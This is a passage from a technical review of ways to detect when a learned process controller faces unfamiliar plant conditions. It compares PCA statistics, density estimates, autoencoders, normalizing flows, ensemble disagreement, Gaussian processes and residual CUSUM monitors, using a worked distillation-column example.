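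*OperAItor* (2026) still uses both statistics to determine when an AI agent should step in to handle a fault in a simulated chemical process. Its PCA model has 42 inputs and keeps 23 components. A fault counts as confirmed when either statistic stays over its limit for three consecutive samples, taken half a minute apart. The inputs include controller outputs as well as measurements. This is useful with any controller, because good control can hold a temperature steady through a disturbance, and an unusual valve position may then be the only sign of trouble.

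Small problems are harder to detect. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) found that the PCA reconstruction error rose clearly during a shutdown, which an operator hardly needs a warning about, and during the start-up that followed, but responded only weakly to minor instabilities.

PCA also assumes that variables move together along straight lines. Kernel PCA allows curves, but the user has to choose a width, which sets how quickly the similarity between two states fades with distance. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, warn that treating one chosen width as certain can lead to overconfident limits and unstable alarms. They calculated T² and SPE for many plausible settings and plotted the results as a band. On the Tennessee Eastman process,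 a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant, the band stayed narrow in normal operation and widened during faults.

### Several modes of normal operation

A plant's operating conditions change with raw materials, product specifications and maintenance, as *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) notes. A single Gaussian fits the resulting data poorly. For example, the column with two products runs at feeds of 80 and 120 t/h, with a standard deviation of 3 t/h around each. The average is 100 t/h, so a Gaussian fitted to all the records gives its best score to a feed of 100 t/h, where the plant has never run.

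A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small Gaussian bump on every record and averaging them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ),

where n is the number of records and K is the bump. The one-class SVM adds up similar bumps, but it gives weight to only some of the records. In a kernel density estimate all the records count equally, so thirty rows from one incident add only thirty bumps to a million. With bumps 3 t/h wide, the density at 100 t/h is more than 30,000 times lower than at either product's usual feed.

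The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps. With bumps 20 t/h wide, the two groups merge and the density at 100 t/h is slightly higher than at 80 or 120. Very narrow bumps make every new minute of data look unusual, because it falls between the old ones. Kernel estimates also need far more data as variables are added. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals makes ten billion cells, and a million records can occupy at most one in 10,000 of them.

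Another option is to fit a separate density for each mode. According to *Monitoring multimode processes*, existing methods generally need training data from every mode. This is a nuisance in fault detection because a new product grade will look like a fault. For an OOD warning, flagging a new mode is closer to what the designer wants, because the operator should know when the plant is in a mode missing from the controller's training.

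### Two early designs for neural networks

In *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, Kramer, Leonard and Ungar describe a network that reports its own reliability. They first applied for a patent on it in September 1991. They had noticed that the Mahalanobis distance works particularly badly for data that are skewed or have several modes, so they built a local density estimate into the network.

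Each unit in the network's middle layer covers one neighbourhood of conditions. Its activation, a_h, is highest at the centre of the neighbourhood and falls towards 0 with distance. After training, the designers calculate a data density ρ_h for each unit, which is the share of training records in its neighbourhood divided by the neighbourhood's volume. In operation, the network gives its usual prediction together with

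ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h).

The terms "1 − max a_h" account for empty space. Suppose only one unit responds, with an activation of 0.1 and a local density of 1 on a scaled axis. The result is 0.1 with those terms, but without them it would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, no matter how far the state was from the unit.

The network also outputs a confidence interval, calculated from its errors on records held back during training. An operator could therefore distinguish a shortage of data from noise in the plant. In a test with one input and training data between −1 and 1, the density measure classified inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99 as extrapolation. The threshold was the lowest density at any training point. The inventors also modelled a simulated chemical reactor using 114 training examples from an hour of operation.

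Pavilion Technologies, later part of Rockwell Automation, patented a related design in the 1990s. *Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data*, by Keeler, Hartman and Ferguson, adds a "validity model" beside the main network. This model sums contributions from the training records near the current input. Closer records contribute more, and records beyond a cutoff contribute nothing. The model then subtracts a constant and passes the result through an S-curve to get the validity. To save computing time, it can count the records in each region instead of measuring every distance. If the validity is too low, the system rejects the proposed control change or makes only part of it.

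The patent also allows a second neural network to learn the validity values. This seems risky because, if engineers train it only on recorded states, it extrapolates in regions with no data, which is where the operator needs the warning. Both documents are patents, so they are better evidence of what the designers intended than of how the systems performed in plants.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the measurements into a few numbers and then reconstructs the measurements from those numbers. PCA does the same with linear transformations, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error serves the same purpose as SPE. The idea is about as old as the two patents. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) used reconstruction accuracy to choose between networks that had learned to drive in different situations.

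Unlike a density, reconstruction error can be low where there are no data. A linear autoencoder that compresses the column's state to one number will reconstruct a feed of 200 t/h with 40 t/h of steam almost perfectly, even though the feed is ten standard deviations too high, because the state follows the usual relationship between feed and steam. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders always have such blind spots. In its experiments with two variables, ordinary nonlinear networks had them too, both far outside the data and in the gap between two clusters. Networks with S-shaped activation functions had less trouble far from the data but were still weak between clusters.

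In tests on images of handwritten digits, the blind areas depended on the random starting values and sometimes vanished and reappeared during training, so an engineer can't rule them out by testing a few known faults. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for states that the network rebuilds too well. A T²-style limit on the compressed values would flag the 200 t/h example, but Bouman and Heskes found that distances among compressed values are not always reliable.

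The problem is worse when a plant has several operating modes. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, Islam and Carden (2026) trained one autoencoder on three modes of the Tennessee Eastman simulation together, and a separate one on each mode. The two approaches did about equally well on standard measures of fault detection. But in a stress test that used transitions between modes to imitate attacks, the combined network missed 77.8% of the scenarios, while the separate networks detected them all. The test has a drawback for OOD warnings, because a network that flags every transition will also flag planned product changes, which the controller may have handled many times in training.

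A variational autoencoder (VAE) comes closer to estimating a true density. It maps each state to a probability distribution over codes rather than a single code, and its training objective favours accurate reconstruction and codes that follow a standard normal distribution. This objective is a lower bound on log p(x), so its negative can serve as an OOD score.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow calculates its density exactly. It is a chain of reversible steps, f, that turns the measurements into numbers z with a standard bell-curve distribution:

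log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The column's Gaussian is a very simple flow, with z₁ = (feed − 100)/10 and z₂ = (steam − 0.2 × feed)/0.5. Many trained flows also shift and scale one variable by amounts that depend on another, but they calculate those amounts with neural networks and stack many such steps, so the density can follow curved relationships between variables.

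*Least Squares and Marginal Log-Likelihood Model Predictive Control using Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses flows as chemical process models inside a predictive controller. Such a model gives the density of the next state given the present one. It does not measure how unusual the present state is, so an OOD warning needs a separate flow.

### When foreign data look more likely

These scores have a serious flaw, which is that they can rate unfamiliar data as less unusual than data like the training set. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a flow trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood, the density a model assigns to an example, than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The average score was 2.39 bits per pixel value for house numbers and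 3.46 for the new CIFAR-10 photographs, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. VAEs and a model that predicts one pixel at a time failed in the same way, and averaging five separately trained flows did not help.

The team's explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the training data, with about the same average pixel values but less variation. The same effect can occur in the column, where D² averages 2 in normal operation. If feed and steam stay centred on their usual values but vary half as much, D² averages 0.5, so the unusually calm plant looks more normal than its own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues derived their result with an approximation and for a restricted type of flow, but they also showed that making images greyer raised their likelihood.

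*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, puts this in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Let P be the training distribution and Q the foreign one. Even with a perfect model, the foreign data have the higher average log-likelihood when

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P),

where H is entropy and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. Foreign data can therefore win by being simple enough, even if they are clearly different.

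A calm plant is usually harmless because its states all lie within the controller's experience, but frozen instruments are more worrying. Suppose a plant has 100 independent measurements, each scaled to unit variance. D² then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a communications fault freezes every reading at its average, D² drops to 0 and the display shows the state as the most normal possible, even though the working plant would almost never produce it.

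Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that would catch this by flagging data whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. It succeeded in several of the difficult image cases. The test is less useful with few variables. In the two-variable column, about one ordinary minute in twenty has a D² below 0.1, so a single low value is weak evidence of an unusual state.

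Other fixes correct the score for how simple the example is. One adds a measure of how well a standard image compressor can shrink the example. Another divides the likelihood by that of a second model, which has learned only the background. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) adjusts entropy using a pretrained network's measure of how similar two examples are in meaning. Image compressors and pretrained image networks have no obvious equivalent for a row of flows and temperatures.

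### Does this happen with plant data?

The published demonstrations use images, and nobody appears to have shown the failure on low-dimensional plant data. The best indirect evidence is reassuring. Kim, Phee and Yoon (*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, 2026) tested a simple flow against 13 other methods on 47 data tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had the best average result, giving the normal row the higher likelihood in about 86% of random pairs of one normal and one abnormal row. It did worse than chance on only one table, where eight of the other methods did too. Plain likelihood also beat the typicality test overall.

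Kim and colleagues count a failure only when most rival methods do clearly better, so a tabular dataset on which every method fails does not count. They attribute the good results to fewer variables and weaker correlation, but plants reliably meet only the first condition. Having few variables may not be enough. When they reduced images to 30 components, a flow trained on one set of photographs ranked them above house numbers 35% of the time, up from 8% with 1,024 components but still worse than chance. The flow's weaker results on tabular data came mostly from strongly correlated datasets, and a plant with hundreds of overlapping instruments produces such data. An engineer can lower this risk by choosing a few informative variables or applying PCA first, as long as SPE still monitors what PCA discards.

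Results from real equipment also favour the older statistics. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, inserted artificial disturbances into recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. Detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the real equipment, where neural detectors had the lowest rates. Blakely also cites Hartung and colleagues' comparison of thirty methods, in which scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulation and no method was consistently best. Neither study tested warnings for a learned controller. Still, T² and SPE are a sensible first choice, and a flow should beat them on the plant's own records before replacing them.

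## What does disagreement among several trained networks reveal?

To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several networks separately for the same task, give them the same measurements, and use the spread among their outputs as the OOD score. This score depends on what the networks would do in the plant's current state, whereas a density estimate measures only how unusual that state is. A wide spread means that the training data did not determine what the output should be. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

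### Building an ensemble

Recent studies of industrial and physical processes use five to 40 networks. Each network starts with its own random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from the full training table or a random sample of it. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025) describes a version that also varies the training settings between networks. In operation, every network receives the same inputs at each control step, and the program calculates the average and standard deviation of their outputs.

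In the invented distillation column, the networks agree at a feed of 100 t/h because the records there would give a network with a different answer a large training error, which training would correct. Training places almost no constraint on the outputs at 140 t/h, which is beyond the recorded range. Many combinations of weights fit that range equally well but give different outputs beyond it, and the random start largely determines which combination a network reaches. If five networks agree at 125 t/h and then continue in straight lines, with slopes ranging from 0.15 to 0.25 tonnes of steam per tonne of feed, their outputs span 1.5 t/h of steam at a feed of 140 t/h.

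Networks usually disagree less in a gap within the training data than outside the range of the data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a sine curve with no training points along one stretch. The uncertainty peaks in the middle of the gap but stays limited, because every candidate curve has to meet the data on both sides. Past the last training point, it grows until it covers the whole output range. In the column with two products, the networks might therefore disagree only mildly in the gap at 100 t/h.

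### Separating noise from disagreement

A network can also estimate the noise in its own prediction. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), each network predicts a whole distribution. Training uses a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted distribution is the true one. If each of M networks gives a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the variance of the combined prediction is

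Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the average noise, and the second is the disagreement between the means.

Suppose five networks forecast the temperature at the bottom of the column, each with a noise variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3 °C). In familiar conditions their means are 120.0, 120.1, 119.9, 120.0 and 120.0 °C, so disagreement adds 0.004 to the variance. In unfamiliar conditions their means are 118, 120, 123, 121 and 118 °C, so disagreement adds 3.6, and the combined standard deviation rises from 0.31 to 1.92 °C. Training on more records from the unfamiliar conditions could reduce the variance from disagreement, but not the noise variance.

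The split is less clean in practice because the networks also estimate the noise, and that estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The total uncertainty can also be too small. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that ensembles needed the noise term to give reasonable uncertainty estimates of forest biomass. Even with it, errors were about 1.76 times as large as the predicted standard deviations implied.

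### Disagreement about the next state, the value or the action

The networks in an ensemble of plant models disagree about what the plant will do next. Their forecasts are in ordinary units, so an operator can compare a range of 118 to 123 °C with the column's limits and, a minute later, with the actual temperature. But they forecast only measured quantities. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on automated driving, warns that networks predicting the next observation may agree even when a hidden vehicle makes the situation uncertain. In the column, an unmeasured heavy component in the feed could have the same effect.

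Many reinforcement learning programs train a critic, a model that estimates an action's value, which is the total reward that will follow it. Durkin and colleagues note that values are hard to estimate for combinations of state and action missing from the historical data. Disagreement among critics indicates that an action's long-run outcome is poorly known. It is a poor number to show an operator because it is in units of reward, and it can be large even when the choice is clear. Suppose five critics value 21 t/h of steam at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and each values 22 t/h one point lower. Their estimates for each action span 20 points, but they all rank 21 t/h higher. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the values of all the actions in a state together, which preserves information about such shared rankings. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025)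 splits uncertainty about value into noise and disagreement, much like the formula above.

Models that score almost the same on test records can also produce different results when used for control. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* describes five critics for the start-up of a simulated polymerisation reactor, built from decision trees and identical except for a random seed. On test records, all five explained between 99.26 and 99.27% of the variation in return, the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting less. When the controller had no penalty for unfamiliar actions, one critic led to a failed start-up in all three of its runs and another in one of three. The other three critics had no failures.

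The policies in an ensemble disagree about the action itself. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to show an operator because it can be expressed in tonnes of steam or per cent of valve opening. But it does not always mean ignorance. If the column could recover with either less feed or more steam, two good policies might choose differently, and the average could be worse than either choice.

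### Five proposed steam changes

Suppose five policies each propose a change in the column's steam for the next minute, and a limit keeps every change within 1 t/h.

| Conditions | Proposed changes (t/h) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.4, −0.1, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Unfamiliar, all at the limit | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

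In the second row, three policies would add steam and two would cut it. An operator who saw only the mean would see a small, ordinary move, because the proposals partly cancel. Their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.42 t/h.

The standard deviation of 0.47 t/h needs a reference point. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), a study of plasma in fusion devices, divides the spread of five networks' predictions by the average spread on validation data. By that rule, the unfamiliar state scores 47 and a typical familiar one scores 1. In the plasma study, the prediction error rose steadily with the spread. However, the calibration error, the mismatch between the stated and actual reliability of the uncertainty intervals, rose from 0.031 in familiar conditions to 0.089 in extrapolation. A standard deviation from five networks is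 also a rough estimate. If the outputs follow a bell curve, it can easily be anywhere from a third to one and a half times the value from a very large ensemble.

The third row is dangerous because all five policies agree on the wrong action. The feed is 140 t/h and the column is flooding, so the steam should be cut. But the policies learned below the flood point, where a cold bottom requires more steam, so they all output roughly the maximum increase. Suppose each network ends with a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Internal outputs of 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 6 then become steam changes between 0.995 and 1.000 t/h. Their standard deviation is 0.002 t/h, a fifth of its value in familiar conditions, so the display would show unusually high confidence while the controller made the flooding worse.

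Engineers can catch this case by measuring the spread of the networks' outputs before the final step compresses them into a limited range. The standard deviation at that point is about 1.1, compared with 0.01 in familiar conditions. This measurement would not help if all the networks had learned the same wrong response with the same magnitude.

### Why networks agree when they are wrong

Shared data is the most basic cause of misleading agreement. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement can vanish while real ignorance remains. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome in one place, but all the training records come from another place, where the coin has no effect. Adding more of those records never reveals how the coin fell, but a single record from the first place does. Similarly, a million rows at feeds below 125 t/h may contain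 no information on whether the column floods at 130 t/h. If every network learns the best prediction the records allow, a 50% chance of either outcome, the networks agree perfectly. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed constant. A display of the total variance could still show this uncertainty, but the formula would classify it as noise.

Young also analyses networks that fit a fixed data set exactly. Their disagreement in unfamiliar directions is left over from the random starting weights, so its size depends on how large the engineer made those weights. Doubling them quadruples the variance, even with the same data. The spread can still support an OOD warning, because it appears in the unfamiliar directions and engineers can compare it with the spread in ordinary operation. But 0.47 t/h is not an estimate of the controller's likely error.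 *Retrainable physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling of sintering across material systems* (2026) likewise presents the spread of its five networks as a description of disagreement, with no stated probability of containing the truth.

Networks that share an architecture can extrapolate alike. If they all use units that flatten far from the data, as Turner and Guiver described, they may all stop responding to the measurements at the same point. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), which examines models of the forces between atoms, suggests that an ensemble's outputs may converge far outside the training data and understate the uncertainty. It recommends adding a measure of distance from the training data. This is also sensible for a plant, because the distance to the nearest training record does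 not depend on what the networks have in common.

Networks trained on one simulator also share its errors. If the simulator leaves out fouling, every network learns that 1 t/h of steam warms the bottom of the column by 2 °C, and they will all still agree when deposits have cut the effect to 1.5 °C. Adding more networks trained on the same simulator would not help. Even with accurate training, five policies that use only current measurements will agree as usual after an equipment change or sensor fault if the readings still look normal.

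### Making the networks differ

One remedy is to add a fixed random function to each network, as *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes. The output becomes

fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) + β pₘ(x),

where gₘ is the part that learns, pₘ is a random network that training never changes, and β sets its strength. Where there are records, gₘ learns to cancel pₘ. Elsewhere it has no reason to, so the random parts show and the outputs spread. The designer chooses β, so the size of the spread remains partly arbitrary. Prior functions also do nothing about a simulator error in conditions that the simulator covered, because every network learns to fit the error.

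Another remedy is to give the networks different data. Random sampling may add little variety. If each network gets a random quarter of the column's million rows, it still gets seven or eight of the thirty minutes at or above 140 t/h, and if those minutes came from one incident, every network learns from it. Dividing the records by month or by raw material would give the networks more varied data, but they would then disagree in some conditions that the full table covers well. To account for simulator errors, engineers could train each network on a differently adjusted simulator, for example with the flood point at 125, 130 or 135 t/h. The networks would then disagree in the conditions that the engineers are unsure about.

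### Tests on simulated tasks, robots and a separator

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of disagreement about value. A program learned to cross a 12-by-4 grid from the left half to a goal in the right half, and the team then swapped the two sides. The ensemble was one network with ten separate outputs, each trained on about a fifth of the data. Throughout training, the outputs disagreed more in the swapped grid than in the familiar one, and adding a prior function widened the difference. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units in a single network, did not reliably separate the two grids and sometimes gave the familiar one the higher uncertainty. The results are averages over 30 runs, so they do not show how often a warning at a single step would have been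 correct.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tried more varied tasks, changing the physics of two simulated balancing problems and corrupting the images in the video game Pong. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar step scores higher than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a cart that balances a pole, with the pole made four times as long, the ensemble reached 0.993 in its best trial but averaged 0.88 over five trials. Its best result was 0.91 in Pong and only 0.62 on a pendulum, where dropout reached 0.73.

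The pendulum task is the most like controlling a valve, because its controller chooses from a continuous range of actions and the score measures disagreement about the action. The other two tasks used disagreement about value and a different learning algorithm, so the comparison does not show why the pendulum was harder. These results may all overstate how well disagreement works for detection, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested it only on altered versions of the tasks where the trained controller failed.

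In a newer test of action disagreement, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026, *SAFE-CHEM*) trained up to 15 policies for a chemistry laboratory robot to handle vials in simulation. Each policy learned from 1,000 demonstrations chosen at random from a set of 4,000. A rule-based backup took over when disagreement stayed above a limit calculated from successful runs. With five policies, the success rate for picking up and placing a vial rose from 63.7% to 98.3%. With 15 policies, the success rate for inserting a vial into a rack rose from 42% to 68%. They report no results for the backup alone, so some of the improvement may simply come from using a better controller more often.

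The insertion task also produced false agreement. Sometimes the policies left a vial slightly out of place without disagreeing enough to trigger the backup, and the backup could not always recover the vial afterward. Without the backup, success at this task fell from 55% to 42% when the ensemble grew from ten policies to 15. Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging more policies made the robot's movements too small, as averaging did with the steam changes above.

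A learned monitor can also go untriggered for most of a run. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) set the limit at a high percentile of the disagreement on expert demonstrations. For one type of learner, disagreement often stayed below that limit, so the signal hardly distinguished between states.

The best evidence from real process equipment concerns estimation rather than control. In *Estimating Dense-Packed Zone Height in Liquid-Liquid Separation*, Velioglu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a one-metre pilot separator for water and octanol, an alcohol that floats on water. They trained 40 networks, identical except for their starting weights, to predict the heights of the liquid layers. The training run covered inlet flows from 0.278 to 0.556 litres per second, and one test run covered a wider range, from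 0.208 to 0.625. In that test, networks whose training included the separator's volume balances tracked the layer of unmerged droplets more accurately than plain networks, and their predictions disagreed less.

The size of the disagreement was less useful. The team fed the variance among the networks into a filter that weighs the model's forecasts against flow readings, but had to divide that variance by 100 because the filter was relying too heavily on the readings. All 40 networks had first trained on data from the same approximate simulator, which also covered the test flows. Some of their agreement at unfamiliar flows may therefore come from that simulator, which on its own wrongly predicted that the separator would flood.

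### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Dropout takes less training than an ensemble because engineers train only one network. They run it several times on the same input, with different units switched off each time, and measure the spread of the outputs. *Dropout MPC* (2024) uses each version of the network as the plant model in a separate predictive controller and applies a weighted average of the controllers' moves. However, all the versions come from one training run, so they may be more alike than separately trained networks.

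A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty without several networks. It starts from a distribution over possible functions and narrows that distribution with the records. The result gives a mean and a standard deviation at any point. Far from the data, the standard deviation rises to a fixed maximum. The main drawback is that doubling the number of records makes each exact training step take about eight times as much computation.

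Grogan and colleagues compared these methods on a noise-free, two-input formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. Within the training range, the exact Gaussian process had about a twentieth of the error of a 40-network ensemble. Outside that range, the two were similarly accurate. The ensemble's predicted distributions scored best in both tests, and dropout was the least accurate method overall. Plant records, with hundreds of noisy inputs, are a harder problem than this formula.

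Comparisons in process control are harder to find. Karacelik (2025) reviewed work on boilers, ventilation and other systems in *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control*, and found inconsistent baselines and few analyses of reliability. The review's table of validation methods lists only one study with an industrial experiment, a 2008 study of a hydraulic turbine.

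The reactor study with the five critics has the clearest recent result. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* also replaces the critic with a Gaussian process, approximated from 500 representative points so that it can handle about 20,000 records. Apart from a small penalty on large moves, the controller picks the action with the highest

μ − κσ,

where μ is the predicted return, σ is its standard deviation and κ sets how strongly the controller avoids uncertainty. With κ = 0, 13 of 15 simulated start-ups failed. In those runs the controller raised the coolant temperature to its upper limit, where the model had no data and simply predicted an average return, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. With κ = 3 there were no failures, and the temperature stayed below 356 K.

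The standard deviation still depended on the choice of kernel, the formula a Gaussian process uses to measure similarity. A second Gaussian process with a different kernel was just as accurate on test records, but it failed in 12 of 15 runs at κ = 0.25 and needed κ = 3 to keep the reactor near familiar conditions. With the first kernel, κ = 0.5 was enough to prevent failures. All runs began from the same state and differed only in measurement noise. The paper suggests that σ could also warn supervisors about poorly supported actions, but it does not test this.

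## Can the controller's forecasts be checked against what the plant then does?

A residual monitor checks a plant model's forecasts against the plant's measurements. Once a minute, the model forecasts the next measurements from the current ones and the control action. The monitor then subtracts the new readings from the forecast to get the prediction residual. Some error is normal, so the monitor compares each residual with the model's errors on records of normal operation that were held back from training. Unusual errors that keep recurring suggest that the plant no longer behaves as it did in the training data.

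A learned policy chooses actions without forecasting the plant's response, so designers have to add a separate model to make the forecasts. With any model, the monitor needs the raw forecast, because many predictive controllers add their latest forecast error to the next forecast to keep it on track. Within a few minutes, this correction removes most of the evidence that the model is wrong.

### A fouled heater behind ordinary readings

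Suppose the invented column runs at a feed of 100 t/h and normally needs 20 t/h of steam to keep its bottom at 120 °C. Each extra t/h of steam eventually warms the bottom by 2 °C, and the temperature covers 30% of the remaining distance to its final value each minute. Deposits then build up on the heating surface until the column needs 20.5 t/h of steam. The controller supplies it, and the temperature stays at 120 °C.

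Every reading is ordinary, and the steam flow is only one standard deviation above the usual rule, so a density estimate scores the state as normal. But the model learned from a clean column, where a steam flow of 20.5 t/h would heat the bottom to 121 °C, so it forecasts 120.3 °C for the next minute. The thermometer still reads 120.0 °C, and the model makes the same error a minute later. Ensemble disagreement would also miss the fault.

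A sticking valve has a similar effect. The controller commands more steam, the flow doesn't change, and the bottom fails to warm as forecast. This mismatch appears only if the model takes the commanded valve position as its input. A model that takes the measured steam flow instead will forecast the temperature correctly, so the engineer also needs to compare the command with the flow to detect the fault.

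A running average of the steam-to-feed ratio would also reveal the fouling in a column with such a simple rule. A model is worth using in plants where no fixed ratio holds for long.

### Adding up small errors

If the model's forecasts normally err with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, an extra error of 0.3 °C is easy to miss in any single minute. The usual remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, trace to a 1954 paper by Page. It keeps a running total:

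Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k).

Here eₜ is the latest residual minus its normal average, and k is a small allowance that the program subtracts at every step. In normal operation this keeps pulling the total back towards zero, but the total climbs when the residuals shift by more than k.

Ten minutes on the fouled column might look like this, with k = 0.15 °C and a warning limit of 1.5 °C:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
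|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast minus reading (°C) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Running total (°C) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.60 |

No single residual reaches 0.9 °C, or three standard deviations, but the total passes the limit in the tenth minute. With no fault, the total would give a false warning about once every 15 hours if errors were independent, and more often if they persisted from one minute to the next. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects readings that are too high.

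A total of signed errors can miss a change in gain. Suppose the deposits reduce the effect of an extra t/h of steam from 2 °C to 1.5 °C. The column then warms less than forecast when the controller adds steam, and cools less than forecast when it cuts steam. These errors have opposite signs and cancel in the total. Engineers can instead add up the sizes of the errors, or multiply each error by the direction of the move that caused it before adding. Both methods still provide little evidence about the effect of steam if the controller hardly changes the steam flow.

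### Accurate forecasts in unfamiliar territory

A residual monitor can fail to raise a warning in conditions that are new to the controller. A feed of 60 t/h, with 12 t/h of steam, is four standard deviations below the column's average feed. If the column still follows the same straight-line rule there, the model forecasts correctly and the residuals stay small. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag et al., 2026) points out that transition models, which forecast the next state from the present state and action, can miss new conditions in the same way.

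The lack of a warning at 60 t/h is reasonable if the controller chooses its moves with the same model, because the model still works there. It is less reassuring if a policy chooses the moves, because the residual tests the model and not the policy's choice. An unfamiliar input might make the policy open a valve fully. If the model correctly forecast that the column would overheat, the residual would stay close to zero while the column overheated. Designers can catch this by also comparing the forecasts with the column's safe limits.

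The warning can also come too late. If the column floods at 130 t/h, a model trained only on lower feed rates can forecast well right up to that point. The residual grows only once flooding has started, while a density-based novelty score would have been rising with the feed.

### Two predictors tested on simulated machines

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, forecast each measurement with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The network learns to predict the range of likely next values from all the readings so far. To look further ahead, the program draws a value from that range, feeds it back in as if it were a reading, and repeats. Five such networks each produce eight forecasts, and the anomaly score is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual reading.

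They tested it on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking. Partway through a run, they introduced a sensor fault or a change in the physics, such as wind or stronger gravity. They chose changes that did not make the controller fail at once, since a crash is easy to detect. For sensor faults, the AUC was at least 0.98 in six of the seven tasks (0.5 is guessing). Changes in the physics were harder to detect, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.87. Replacing the memory with a fixed window of recent readings lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.78 on one task and from 0.87 to 0.80 on another.

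A longer forecast horizon makes slow sensor drift easier to detect but delays the check. Suppose a thermometer halfway up the column drifts by 0.01 °C a minute, and the controller doesn't use its reading. A one-minute forecast starts from a reading that has already drifted, so it is off by only 0.01 °C. A forecast made an hour earlier is off by 0.6 °C, but it can't be checked until the hour has passed. In Danesh and Fern's tests, horizons of 10 and 20 steps helped detect slow sensor drift, but they did worse than a one-step horizon when sensors suddenly read zero, and they increased the detection delay by about the length of the horizon.

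With one-step forecasts, Danesh and Fern's CUSUM warnings came three to seven steps after the change on average, but they were also on during 7 to 17% of normal steps. In a plant with one step a minute, 10% would mean six minutes of false warning in every normal hour. Danesh and Fern say practical use requires a rate orders of magnitude lower.

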